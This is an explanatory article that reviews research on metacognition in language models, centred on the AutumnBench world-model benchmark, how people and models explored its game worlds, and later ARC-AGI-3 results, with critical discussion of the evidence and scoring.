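# Metacognition in AI systems: are experimental design, uncertainty estimation and belief revision missing capabilities?

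## What is metacognition, and which parts of it are said to be missing from AI?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. It includes judging how well one knows something and using that judgement to decide whether to look it up, try again, ask somebody or stop. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, mostly in connection with memory and learning. Since about 2023, AI researchers have been asking whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, have anything like it. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of that research, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call metacognition a hallmark of intelligence that people often consider missing from AI.

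In October 2025, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) made a more specific version of the complaint. The team had 517 people and three language models explore small, unfamiliar game worlds, then tested what they had learned. The people did better. The team argued that most current training aims to improve priors, which are what a system believes, or how it tends to interpret things, before it meets a task. They thought better priors alone would not close the gap. Human-level performance, they wrote, "requires advances in metacognitive capabilities", and they listed strategic experimental design (choosing what to try), better uncertainty quantification (knowing how unsure to be) and flexible belief updating (changing one's mind).

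Warrier and colleagues later changed that wording. They posted the paper on 22 October 2025, revised it that December, and published it in 2026 at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, under a longer title, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The ICML version covers five models instead of three and makes a weaker claim, that matching people "likely requires not only better priors" and memory "but also advances in" the same three skills. This clearly includes priors in what is needed, whereas the October sentence could be read as dismissing them. The word "metacognitive" no longer appears in the discussion. In the conclusion, Warrier and colleagues concede that establishing a causal link would take experiments in which the researcher changes how a player explores and sees whether the score changes too.

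The softer version fits the evidence better. Even in October, the team's premises were more cautious than its conclusion. The team only conjectured that people restart a game world to test ideas about it, and wrote of a "possible link" between restarting and learning. The October discussion also rests on just two observed differences, in experimenting and in belief updating. Uncertainty estimation had the least support of the three skills. It appears in the closing list but has no paragraph of its own, and the 2026 abstract leaves it out, attributing the gap to exploration and belief updating.

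### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell named metacognition in the 1970s, but AI researchers usually borrow a later model from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object level remembers, reads or solves problems, and the meta level keeps an updated model of what the object level is doing. Information passes between them in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compare to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Monitoring corresponds to listening, because the meta level receives information about the state of the object level. The meta level can also make the object level start, continue or stop something, and this control corresponds to speaking. Control returns no information about the object level, so a system that controls its own thinking also needs a separate way to monitor it.

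Their example is a student preparing for an exam. She looks over the material, judges which items will be hard and plans more time for those. As she studies each item, she estimates how well she would recall it in the exam and compares that with her target level of mastery. She keeps studying the item, perhaps with a different technique, until her estimate matches the target, and then moves on.

The loop can still give a bad result when control works well but monitoring is inaccurate. In an experiment that Nelson and a colleague had published two years earlier, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. They recalled 49 percent. A natural explanation is that they stopped when they felt ready but felt ready much too soon, though motivation may also have played a part.

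Nelson and Narens also describe the opposite failure, in which a mechanism has information about the system but no influence on it. Some researchers think language models are in roughly that position. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI agents, treats metacognitive monitoring of a whole task as a gap in how developers build these agents, but attributes the remaining problem to control. The confidence that models report correlates with whether they are right, but they can still fail to use such signals when they choose an action.

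*MIRROR* (2026) tests sixteen models on 5,000 questions and 597 composite tasks to see whether they act on what they know about their own abilities. Often they did not, and they were poor at predicting their own performance on tasks that combine several abilities. *MIRROR* concludes that scaffolding outside the model would do more to make agents safer than better self-knowledge would. If that is right, the claim that AI lacks metacognition is too broad, because models do some monitoring of themselves but mostly fail to use it to guide their actions.

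### A word with many uses

Some AI papers with "metacognition" in their titles are about something other than this loop. Liu and colleagues found no agreed definition for language models, and the word often just means that a model looks over its answer and revises it. Elsewhere in the work they review, "metacognitive confidence" is a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A "meta-reasoning" test has models grade solutions and identify the faulty steps. A stricter proposal, called "meta-reflection", requires observable signs that a model changed its strategy when the task changed and keeping the old strategy would have hurt its performance.

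These are different abilities, and a result about one may tell us little about the others. A confidence score involves monitoring but not control. Self-correction looks like control, but a model may rewrite its answer because the prompt told it to, without judging its own state. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by applying three questions to every finding: what exactly the model monitors, how anyone knows that it does, and whether the result affects its next step. Few claims about metacognition in AI have satisfactory answers to all three.

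A model's stated confidence is also hard to rely on. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025), researchers usually think that human confidence rests on a second evaluation, separate from the thinking that produced the answer. Language models may form no such evaluation unless they are prompted to or a developer builds it in. Nelson and Narens had a similar worry about human introspection. They proposed treating people's reports about their own minds as behaviour to be explained, much as an optician studies a telescope's distortions instead of trusting it to show the sky as it is. This approach also suits language models, because "I'm 90 percent sure" is output that may or may not reflect whether the answer is right.

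### The three skills, and the terms they depend on

Warrier and colleagues introduce their subject with the example of a kitchen, which can also illustrate most of the terms used here. Someone who cooks in the same kitchen every day builds a world model of it, an internal account of how a place works that is good enough to predict it and plan in it. The cook can tell from the steam when a covered pot will be done. Suppose the same cook arrives at a holiday rental expecting the knives to be in the top drawer. That expectation is a prior. "The left-hand knob runs the back ring" is a hypothesis, a guess specific enough to be wrong. Evidence is anything that bears on the guess, such as the back ring staying cold when the cook turns the knob. Belief updating means changing the probability assigned to a hypothesis when new evidence arrives.

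The players in the game worlds had two actions with no exact counterpart in a kitchen. A reset returned the world to its starting state. A no-op let one time step pass without the player acting, so the player could see what changed by itself.

The AI players in this line of research are mostly reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate thinking before they answer or act. To play a game, a model needs a harness, the software that supplies observations, memory and tools and carries out the model's actions. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, and they point out that the world model can sit outside the language model. For example, an agent can keep a map, a file of notes or a small simulation program and consult it when needed. Experimental design, uncertainty estimation and belief revision can also be handled outside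 the language model. A model may have no reliable sense of its own uncertainty while the harness keeps a reliable record of which hypotheses have not been ruled out, so it matters whether a claim about "missing" abilities concerns the model or the whole agent.

Experimental design here means choosing the action whose result will best distinguish between rival hypotheses. An action's expected information gain is the average amount by which its possible results would reduce uncertainty. If a system has four knobs, turning one at a time has a higher expected information gain than turning all four at once, and sometimes waiting is the most informative action.

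Uncertainty estimation is judging how likely an answer is to be right. It involves both calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, and discrimination, which is how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that states 70 percent confidence in every answer and gets 70 percent of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

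Belief revision means changing one's view as much as the evidence warrants, and no more. It includes noticing that a rule that used to hold no longer does. The models in the October paper sometimes recognised that new observations contradicted what they had learned but kept relying on the old rule.

The term "metacognitive" fits two of these three capabilities well. Uncertainty estimation is monitoring, almost by definition, and experimental design is control, because it involves choosing what to check next. Belief revision fits less clearly. A simple statistical program can change the odds on a hypothesis without any picture of its own workings, and that is ordinary object-level thinking. Belief revision becomes metacognitive when it involves deciding that something one has learned needs revising, which is what Warrier and colleagues had in mind in October when they wrote of a limitation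 in "meta-reasoning". The claim loses little without the label, since one can ask whether models lack these skills without settling what to call them.

### Three ways to read the claim

The modest version of the claim is a diagnosis that these skills are where current models fall short of people. When the claim was made, in 2025, those models were Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Testing the diagnosis requires comparing people and models in the same worlds and recording what each did as well as how they scored. The finding that people reset more often comes from such a comparison, but this difference in behaviour may not be the cause of the difference in scores. A diagnosis also goes out of date, so it has to be tested again on each new generation of models. A model that explored as people do but still scored badly would count against it as much as one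 that closed the gap.

A stronger version of the claim is that these skills are distinct from prior knowledge and general ability, so a system could have plenty of both and still lack the skills. Comparing models with people can't establish this, because they differ in too many ways at once. Researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest constant. They can remove a component, which is called ablation, for example by deleting the harness's list of rival hypotheses and measuring how far the score falls. They can also add one. If a model is given the full record of a skilled player's experiments and still infers the wrong rules, its own choice of experiments was not the only problem. However, an addition can supply knowledge along with the skill. A prompt that suggests trying a reset may improve the model's experimenting in general, or it may just give the model a useful fact about these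 particular games.

It also matters whether these skills are general. Steyvers and Peters report that human metacognition seems to be partly shared across domains and partly specific to each, and they consider the question increasingly pressing for language models. If a model learns to judge its own medical answers but its judgement in a game doesn't improve, the skill starts to look like more knowledge about medicine. Comparing successive models helps a little, because if all three skills rise in step with general ability, it is harder to argue that they are separate. That wouldn't settle the question, since distinct things can grow together, as height and vocabulary do in children.

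The strongest reading is that human-level performance is impossible without the three skills. The word "requires" in the October text suggests this reading, while "likely requires" is closer to a forecast. A single counterexample would refute the strong claim, but no number of failures by systems that lack the skills could prove it, since the next system might succeed. The obvious candidate for a counterexample is a model whose priors suit the task so well that it seldom needs to experiment or revise its beliefs. Showing that this model lacks the skills would require a measure of each skill that does not depend on the task score. Inferring good experimenting from success alone would make the claim true by definition, so no result could refute it.

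The definition of human-level performance also matters. A player with unlimited time and resets can learn a small world by trying nearly everything, with little need to choose experiments well. Choosing well matters more if the player must learn the game in as few actions as a person playing for the first time, because each poor experiment uses up some of those actions.

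## What did the AutumnBench experiment measure, and what does it show?

In the experiment behind the claim, players explored each small game world until they chose to stop. Their score depended only on what they did in a separate test afterwards, not on speed. The team calls this procedure WorldTest and the collection of game worlds AutumnBench. The same procedure works for a person, a language model or any other program, whatever form its world model takes, because the score depends only on behaviour.

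### From free exploration to a scored test

Each trial begins with a briefing on the kind of test to come. The player then enters an interaction phase, which has no goal or reward. To work out the rules, the player can click on cells, press arrow keys, wait, or reset the world as often as it likes. It also decides when to move on to the test, which takes some metacognition, because a player that overestimates its understanding will move on too early. The test takes place in a new environment derived from the first, with a definite task and a score.

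AutumnBench has 43 worlds, each a square grid of coloured cells between 3 and 25 cells across. Seventeen of the worlds are partly random. The team wrote them as programs of 5 to 141 lines in a language called Autumn. Some worlds follow simple physics, and others borrow from familiar games, contain other agents with their own goals, or require the player to use tools. Players see only the colours on the grid, so they have to infer any hidden variables. In the team's example of an Autumn program, the player moves a grey probe around to look for buried treasure. A blue bar along the top shows roughly how far away the nearest treasure is, but nobody tells the player what the bar means or that its readings are noisy. Anyone can play a selection of the tasks on the project page (Warrier, Nguyen and Naim, 2026), which also shows examples of how a person and three models explored.

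Each world has three tasks, for 129 problems in all. In masked-frame prediction, the player steps through a recording of the world that includes the action at each moment. Towards the end, a patch of the grid is hidden, and the player picks which of six options belongs there in the final frame. In planning, the player sees a target pattern for part of the grid and must produce it by acting in the world. It can no longer reset, so a mistake may be permanent. In change detection, the world starts with its old rules, and then one of them changes. The player acts until it notices something wrong, reports a change, and picks the frame in which it happened.

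Answers to the first two tasks are either right or wrong, but change detection gives partial credit for late answers. Let t* be the first frame that could not have occurred under the old rules, and t the frame that the player picks. Picking t* or the frame just before it earns full marks, and picking anything earlier earns nothing. For later frames the score is

1.377 / (1 − x·e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t / t*.

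Suppose the change first shows at frame 20. An answer of frame 20 scores 1, frame 40 scores about 0.71, frame 60 about 0.44 and frame 100 about 0.25. A late answer never scores below about 0.2, so a false alarm lowers the score more than a very late detection does.

### How people and models scored

The team collected 20 attempts at each problem from 517 participants, who did about five problems each. Because some participants tried much harder than others, the team used the 80th percentile of the 20 scores on each problem rather than the average. This was meant to represent a person who engages seriously with the task, and it came to 90.2 percent.

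The human score of 90 percent is closer to what capable, attentive people can do than to what a typical person does. It uses the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so a right-or-wrong problem gets full marks if just five attempts succeeded. The team had a good reason to discount careless participants, since someone who clicks through a study for the money tells us little about human ability. But each model had only one attempt at each problem. A fairer comparison would give a model 20 attempts too and credit it with any problem it solved in at least five of them, which would probably raise its score.

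The models' scores were far lower. The table gives them in percent, with the year the team first reported results for each model. It includes two models that the team added to study cost, Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

| Model | Year | Overall | Masked-frame prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 |
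| o3 | 2025 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 19.9 | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 19.4 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 |

With one attempt at each of 129 problems, chance alone would move a model's overall score by about four percentage points in either direction, so the order of o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet means little. (Claude 4 Sonnet's three task scores actually average 24.9, slightly below the overall figure the team gives.) But chance can't explain the gap of more than 60 points between the 2025 models and the human reference, and even much more generous scoring of the models would be unlikely to close it.

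The team also tested random button presses. Given up to 1,000 steps, random play reached the goal in 39.9 percent of the planning problems on average, more than any of the 2025 models did. The comparison is not quite fair, because models could quit when they were stuck and may have stopped long before 1,000 steps. Random play always reached the goal in nine worlds and never did in 13, so some of the problems are easy to solve by chance. A player can therefore solve some planning problems without a correct world model, although *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* describes the tests as solvable only by a player that has one.

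Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B scored lower on change detection than a simple random strategy would. Random play triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80 percent of problems on average. A player that pressed buttons at random for that long and then picked the last frame would score at least 0.2 whenever the change had happened, or at least 16 percent overall. The three models must often have raised false alarms, failed to trigger the change or given no usable answer.

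Knowing the rules perfectly was not enough for a high score either. The team built an agent with direct access to the program behind each world, and it did significantly worse than people on all three tasks. The agent could plan only ten steps ahead, and it searched for changes by acting randomly. So a model that scores badly may have learned the rules correctly but failed to use them.

The team tested Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether newer models were making the benchmark too easy, using the same prompts and allowing one attempt at each problem. It scored 39.9 percent, well above the previous best of 27.5, and was the first model to score above zero in two worlds where earlier models had failed all three tasks. In another 12 worlds, every model still scored zero on all three. All of the improvement over o3 came from prediction and planning. On change detection, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse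 than o3, and about as well as a player that always answers far too late. Opus 4.6 is the newest model in the paper and dates from early 2026. Later results on ARC-AGI-3, another set of unfamiliar games, give reason not to assume that the gap is still as wide.

On the project page, Warrier and colleagues also report that scaling compute improves performance in only some of the worlds. They ranked the 2025 models by cost per problem and found that the more expensive ones scored higher in 25 of the 43 worlds. In their paper, they conclude that the other 18 reveal fundamental limits that extra resources can't overcome. But expensive models differ from cheap ones in their training as well as in how much computation they use. To find out whether more computation helps, the team would have to run the same model with different amounts of computation. The worlds where cost made no difference also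 tended to be very easy or very hard, which would hide any effect.

### How people and models explored

Most of the evidence that people and models explored differently comes from records of what they did before the test.

In the October 2025 version, resets and no-ops each made up 12.5 percent of people's actions. Together they made up 11.5 percent of actions for o3 and 2.1 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. (The same passage puts every model below 7 percent, which contradicts the o3 figure.) These are shares of distinct actions, not of button presses. Clicks on two different cells count as two actions, but a reset seems to count once however often the player uses it. The shares therefore depend partly on how many different cells a player clicks. People also reset more often than the models in a separate count of resets, which is better evidence.

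A bigger problem with the no-op comparison is that people could enter no-ops without choosing to. They played in real time, at three to eight frames a second, and the interface entered a no-op whenever they pressed nothing, so they could see what a world did by itself just by hesitating. For the models, the game didn't advance until they acted, so a model had to choose a no-op over all the other actions to see the same thing. The models may well have been bad at choosing to wait, but people didn't need that skill in this experiment.

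The team also looked at how players used resets. A player who wants to know what a particular click does can reset the world and repeat the same moves without the click, so the actions before and after the reset will be nearly the same. The team measured this similarity by finding the longest series of actions that appears in the same order on both sides of a reset, allowing gaps, and dividing its length by the length of the stretch compared. If a player does "right, right, click, wait" before a reset and "right, right, wait, wait" after it, the longest shared series is "right, right, wait", and the ratio is 0.75. People averaged 0.637. The models ranged from 0.188 for o3 to 0.360 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each differed from people by far more than chance would explain.

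The team takes this as a sign that people deliberately test hypotheses, which would fit earlier research on how people learn about causes. But it counted no-ops as actions here too, because it considers a decision to wait informative. If a person presses one key a second in a world that runs at three frames a second, the record contains two automatic no-ops for every key press. Any two stretches of that record share a series of no-ops at least two thirds as long as the stretch, which is enough for a ratio of about 0.67. People could therefore reach the human average without repeating any experiment on purpose. Unless the team had already removed the automatic no-ops, it would need to recalculate the ratio without them to show that people were replaying their moves.

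Another measure, normalised perplexity, tracks how focused a player's actions become. The team slides a window along the record of play and calculates the share p(a) of each action a within it. The entropy of these shares is H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), and the perplexity, P = 2^H, is roughly the number of actions the player is choosing among. The normalised perplexity is (P − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of different actions in the window, and it lies between 0 and 1.

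If a window contains eight actions of four kinds and the player uses each kind twice, the normalised perplexity is 1. If the player uses one kind five times and the others once each, the entropy is about 1.55 bits, the perplexity is 2.93 and the normalised value is 0.64. People had lower values than the models, both over the whole interaction and at the end. The team interprets this as a sign that people moved quickly from random presses to purposeful ones. This is plausible, but a bored player who keeps pressing the same key would also have a low value.

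Rule coverage is a more direct measure of what players had a chance to learn. Each Autumn program contains conditional rules, such as "if the player clicks here, this object moves", and coverage is the share of those rules that take effect at least once while the player explores. People triggered 92.5 percent of the rules on average, while the models ranged from 69.3 percent for Qwen3-235B to 82.5 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model also tended to score better in worlds where it triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. The weakest correlation, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not statistically significant.

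The highest of these correlations, 0.397 for Claude 4 Sonnet, means that coverage accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in that model's scores from world to world. Even this may overstate the importance of coverage, because a world with few and simple rules is probably easier both to cover and to answer questions about. Claude 4 Sonnet's coverage was only ten points lower than people's, but its overall score was almost 65 points lower, so failing to trigger the rules can't be the main reason for the gap in scores. The model must have learned less from what it saw, or used what it learned less well.

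The evidence on clicking is weaker than the team suggests. The team writes that people clicked on more different cells than every model in every world, but in its own table at least one model equalled or exceeded people in about a third of the worlds. In the world labelled XHGKQ, people clicked on one cell on average and o3 on more than 11. People clicked far more widely than models in some worlds. In one, they averaged 75.7 different cells, and no model averaged more than 23.3. The team also observed that models kept pressing all four arrow keys while people stopped using actions that had no effect. If so, people adapted to each world, which is a better description of good exploration than clicking everywhere.

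### One model's notes

The team published the complete notes that Claude 4 Sonnet kept during a masked-frame problem in a world labelled 6JVMF. The grid is 16 cells wide and black except for one blue cell near the middle. The model pressed the right arrow, saw the blue cell move left, and wrote that the controls seemed reversed. It then recorded that the up and down arrows also moved the cell left. When the cell reached the left edge, it went back and forth whichever arrow the model pressed.

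The test-phase recording suggests a simpler explanation, because in it the blue cell moved around even when the player did nothing. The cell had probably been drifting at random all along, and the model had attributed each movement to the key it had just pressed. A single no-op during exploration would have been very informative, because the cell would have moved without a keypress.

The model came close to finding this out. It considered whether the world might change by itself, but it tested the idea with the wrong action, "step", which is meant to advance the recording in the test phase. When nothing happened, the model concluded that there was no automatic movement. The system prompt may have contributed to the mistake by listing "step" alongside "noop", although the shorter list of actions that the model received at each turn included "noop" and left out "step".

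In the test phase, the model noticed that the movement differed from what it had seen before. It looked for a regular pattern, declared one confirmed, and had to give it up in the next frame. Its notes never mention that the movement might be random. In the end it preferred the option whose blue cells best matched the places where the recorded player had clicked, though it had just watched a blue cell wander for several frames. This could be a failure to revise a belief or the result of a prior that every movement follows a rule.

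The model may also have misread the grid. It described a change in the cell's position from (7, 7) to (6, 7) as a move left while exploring, but as a move up during the test. People saw coloured squares on a screen and would have been very unlikely to make this mistake. The models received each grid as rows of colour names, so a grid of this size was a list of 256 words. Some of what looks like poor reasoning may therefore be difficulty reading the grid.

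Rule coverage would probably not have revealed the main failure in 6JVMF, because it counts only conditional rules, and Autumn programs specify an object's default behaviour separately. A model could trigger every conditional rule in a world and still not infer that the objects move by themselves.

### Other explanations and the team's checks

All of this evidence is correlational, as the team accepts. The evidence on belief updating is also less systematic than the evidence on exploration. The team reported in October that models often kept to their old rules, but it gave an example of a model's reasoning rather than a count of how often this happened. The change-detection scores come closest to measuring belief updating, but a player can fail that task for other reasons, such as never having learned the original rules.

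The experiment did not measure how sure players were, so the results can't show whether the models were overconfident. Normalised perplexity uses entropy, but it describes how varied a player's actions are, not how uncertain its beliefs are. The team could easily have measured calibration by asking players for a probability for each of the six options in masked-frame prediction.

In theory, good uncertainty estimates should help with these tasks. In an appendix, the team describes how a system that predicts each frame could detect a change. The system would calculate its surprise at a new frame, −log p, where p is the probability it had given to that frame, and report a change when this was more than κ times the average surprise it expected. Suppose a cell normally moves to one of its four neighbours at random. Each move has a probability of a quarter, so the actual and expected surprise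 are both 2 bits. If κ is 2, the system reports a change only when the surprise exceeds 4 bits, which means the frame had a probability below one sixteenth.

A player that wrongly believes the cell is predictable will raise false alarms, and one that expects too much randomness will miss real changes. Such mistakes would fit the models' low change-detection scores. But if handling uncertainty were the models' main weakness, one would expect them to do worse in the partly random worlds than in the fully predictable ones. The October version reports that they did significantly better, while people did about equally well in both. The random worlds may have been easier for the models for some other reason.

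People and models probably also differed in how much they explored. The team says their interactions differed in length by a factor of about ten. It doesn't say which were longer, but at several frames a second, people's almost certainly were. Many of the extra frames would be automatic no-ops, but even those provide information about a world that changes by itself. If people saw much more of each world, the gap might be due less to clever experiments than to patience or better judgement about when to stop.

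The team checked whether the models had enough room for long explorations. Each request to a model included the full history of its interaction with the world. On average, this history filled 1.3 percent of the text that Claude 4 Sonnet can handle at once and 23.3 percent of what o3 can handle, so most explorations ended long before the models ran out of space. The team also compared longer and shorter explorations by the same model, adjusting for the difficulty of each world. Exploring for longer made no difference to o3's score and was associated with slightly better scores for Qwen3-235B. Explorations by the two Claude and Gemini models that the team examined varied too little in length for the same test. The results for o3 suggest that telling a model to explore for longer would not be enough, though a model that explored ten times longer might behave quite differently.

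Another possibility is that the prompts were bad. The team tried three alternatives on 24 of the problems: one with more explicit instructions, one improved by an automatic tool, and one with worked examples from the tutorial that people received. No single prompt was best for all three models, and none brought any model above 27 percent. The team describes the differences as modest, typically under ten points, but Claude 4 Sonnet's score ranged from 6.3 percent with the automatically improved prompt to 26.1 percent with the original. Part of this range is probably noise, since there were so few problems. The results make it unlikely that slightly better wording would have closed the gap, but they don't show what would happen if a prompt pointed out that waiting and resetting are useful experiments.

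The team also compared how six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, ranked on AutumnBench and on other tests. The ranking was almost the same as on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems (rank correlation 0.89), but much less similar to the ranking on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest (0.26). The team sees this as support for the idea that AutumnBench measures an ability that also matters outside games, since programmers too have to learn how a system behaves by interacting with it.

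Six models are too few to be confident about this, and the same result may count against the idea that AutumnBench reveals separate missing skills. If the benchmark ranks models much as a software test does, it may largely measure how well they work as agents. Change detection is an exception, since its correlation with SWE-bench Verified is only 0.26. The team suggests that this task requires counterfactual reasoning, which existing benchmarks do not directly assess. It is also the task on which Claude Opus 4.6 made no progress over o3, so it is the best candidate in AutumnBench for an ability that does not simply improve along with the rest. But all six models scored below 23 percent on it, and differences between such low scores may be mostly noise.

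## Do newer models still fall behind people in unfamiliar environments?

The best evidence about models newer than those in AutumnBench comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The leading models then scored below 1 percent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent, generally using fewer actions than people did. Its score fell to 62.7 percent with a harness that discarded its private reasoning after every move.

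### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the controls do or what winning involves. The player has to work out what counts as winning as well as the rules. Nothing changes until the player acts, so a model can take any amount of time to think between moves.

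The designers tried to make prior knowledge less useful. According to the Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents, which psychologists call core knowledge. They contain no letters or digits, no recognisable pictures such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

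Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned from the earlier ones. Players are also unlikely to win by luck. The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient about the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. In ls20, for example, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. AutumnBench's planning problems were much easier to solve by chance.

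The Foundation divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are easier by design, so models will usually score higher on them than on the others. The Foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, with a small risk that the games leak to the companies that run those models. It reserves another 55 fully private games for its annual competition.

### The human baseline and the score

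The Foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had a 90-minute session and one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after about 20 minutes. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people completed every level.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) summed up the results as "Humans score 100%", meaning that people collectively solved every game. A typical tester did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42 percent) completed every level. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

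The score measures action efficiency, or how few actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the level score is

min(1.15, (h / a)²).

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A model that also takes 20 scores 100 percent, one that takes 40 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 4 percent. At that point the test stops, because models get at most five times the baseline. A model that takes 10 actions scores 115 percent, the maximum for a level. (The technical report's printed formula squares the cap as well, which would allow 132 percent, but its text gives 115.)

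Later levels count for more. In a seven-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 7, out of a total of 28. A model's score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes, so speed on the early levels doesn't make up for failing later ones. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed only the first level of ka59, a seven-level game. It took 37 actions and scored 2.04 percent for the game. That score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, which gives a level score of (28/37)², or 57 percent. Multiplying this by the level's 1/28 share of the total weight gives about 2 percent.

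The Foundation originally set each level's baseline by the second-best player, but on at least one level a lucky early choice could produce a result that other players couldn't match. Around the time of the launch, it switched to the median of the players who completed the level. It also raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 percent. ARC Prize estimates that the two changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of both people and AI. The best models scored about that much in total at launch, but later gains were much larger.

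The median leaves out everyone who gave up, so a score of 100 percent is still better than the average tester's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

### The scores in 2026

ARC Prize has used two main harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It provides no tools, and a model can carry its thinking forward only by writing it in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize introduced with the GPT-6 Astra results in September, uses the model company's own features for long tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history to shorten it (compaction).

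The table gives scores on the semi-private games, in percent.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.40 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
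| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1 (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) gives the latest models' scores by harness in *ARC Prize 2026*, which covers the results that the Foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter scores in Faisal, so its scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon are probably adapter scores too.

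TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still remarkable for two months.

On either harness, the best models now do better than the average human tester. Even GPT-6 Astra's lower score, 62.7 percent, is well above the 48 percent that OpenAI estimates for the average tester, and the model was playing harder games. The testers had limited time and only a small reward for persevering, so their scores reflect ordinary first attempts, and patient players would no doubt do better.

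Many smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6 percent in November. Inkling 2 Small had scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation's previous benchmark, in which a player sees several pairs of grids and has to infer the rule that turns one into the other. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and less than 8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from evidence someone else has chosen is evidently easier for these models than playing a game in which they have to collect it themselves. But the games also require a goal, a plan and a much longer memory, so poor experiments alone can't explain the difference.

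### How the early models failed

In the spring, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they scored so badly. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. People then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize analyzed separate runs in which it asked the model for more explicit explanations.

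In the most common failure, the model noticed what an action did but didn't work out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and two steps later it saw another key dip it in paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero. Better experiments would hardly have helped, because the model had already made the observations it needed.

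The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. Their reasoning referred to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and many others. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout and wasted its actions on moves that would have made sense in Breakout. It was slow to give up the comparison when the game didn't behave as expected.

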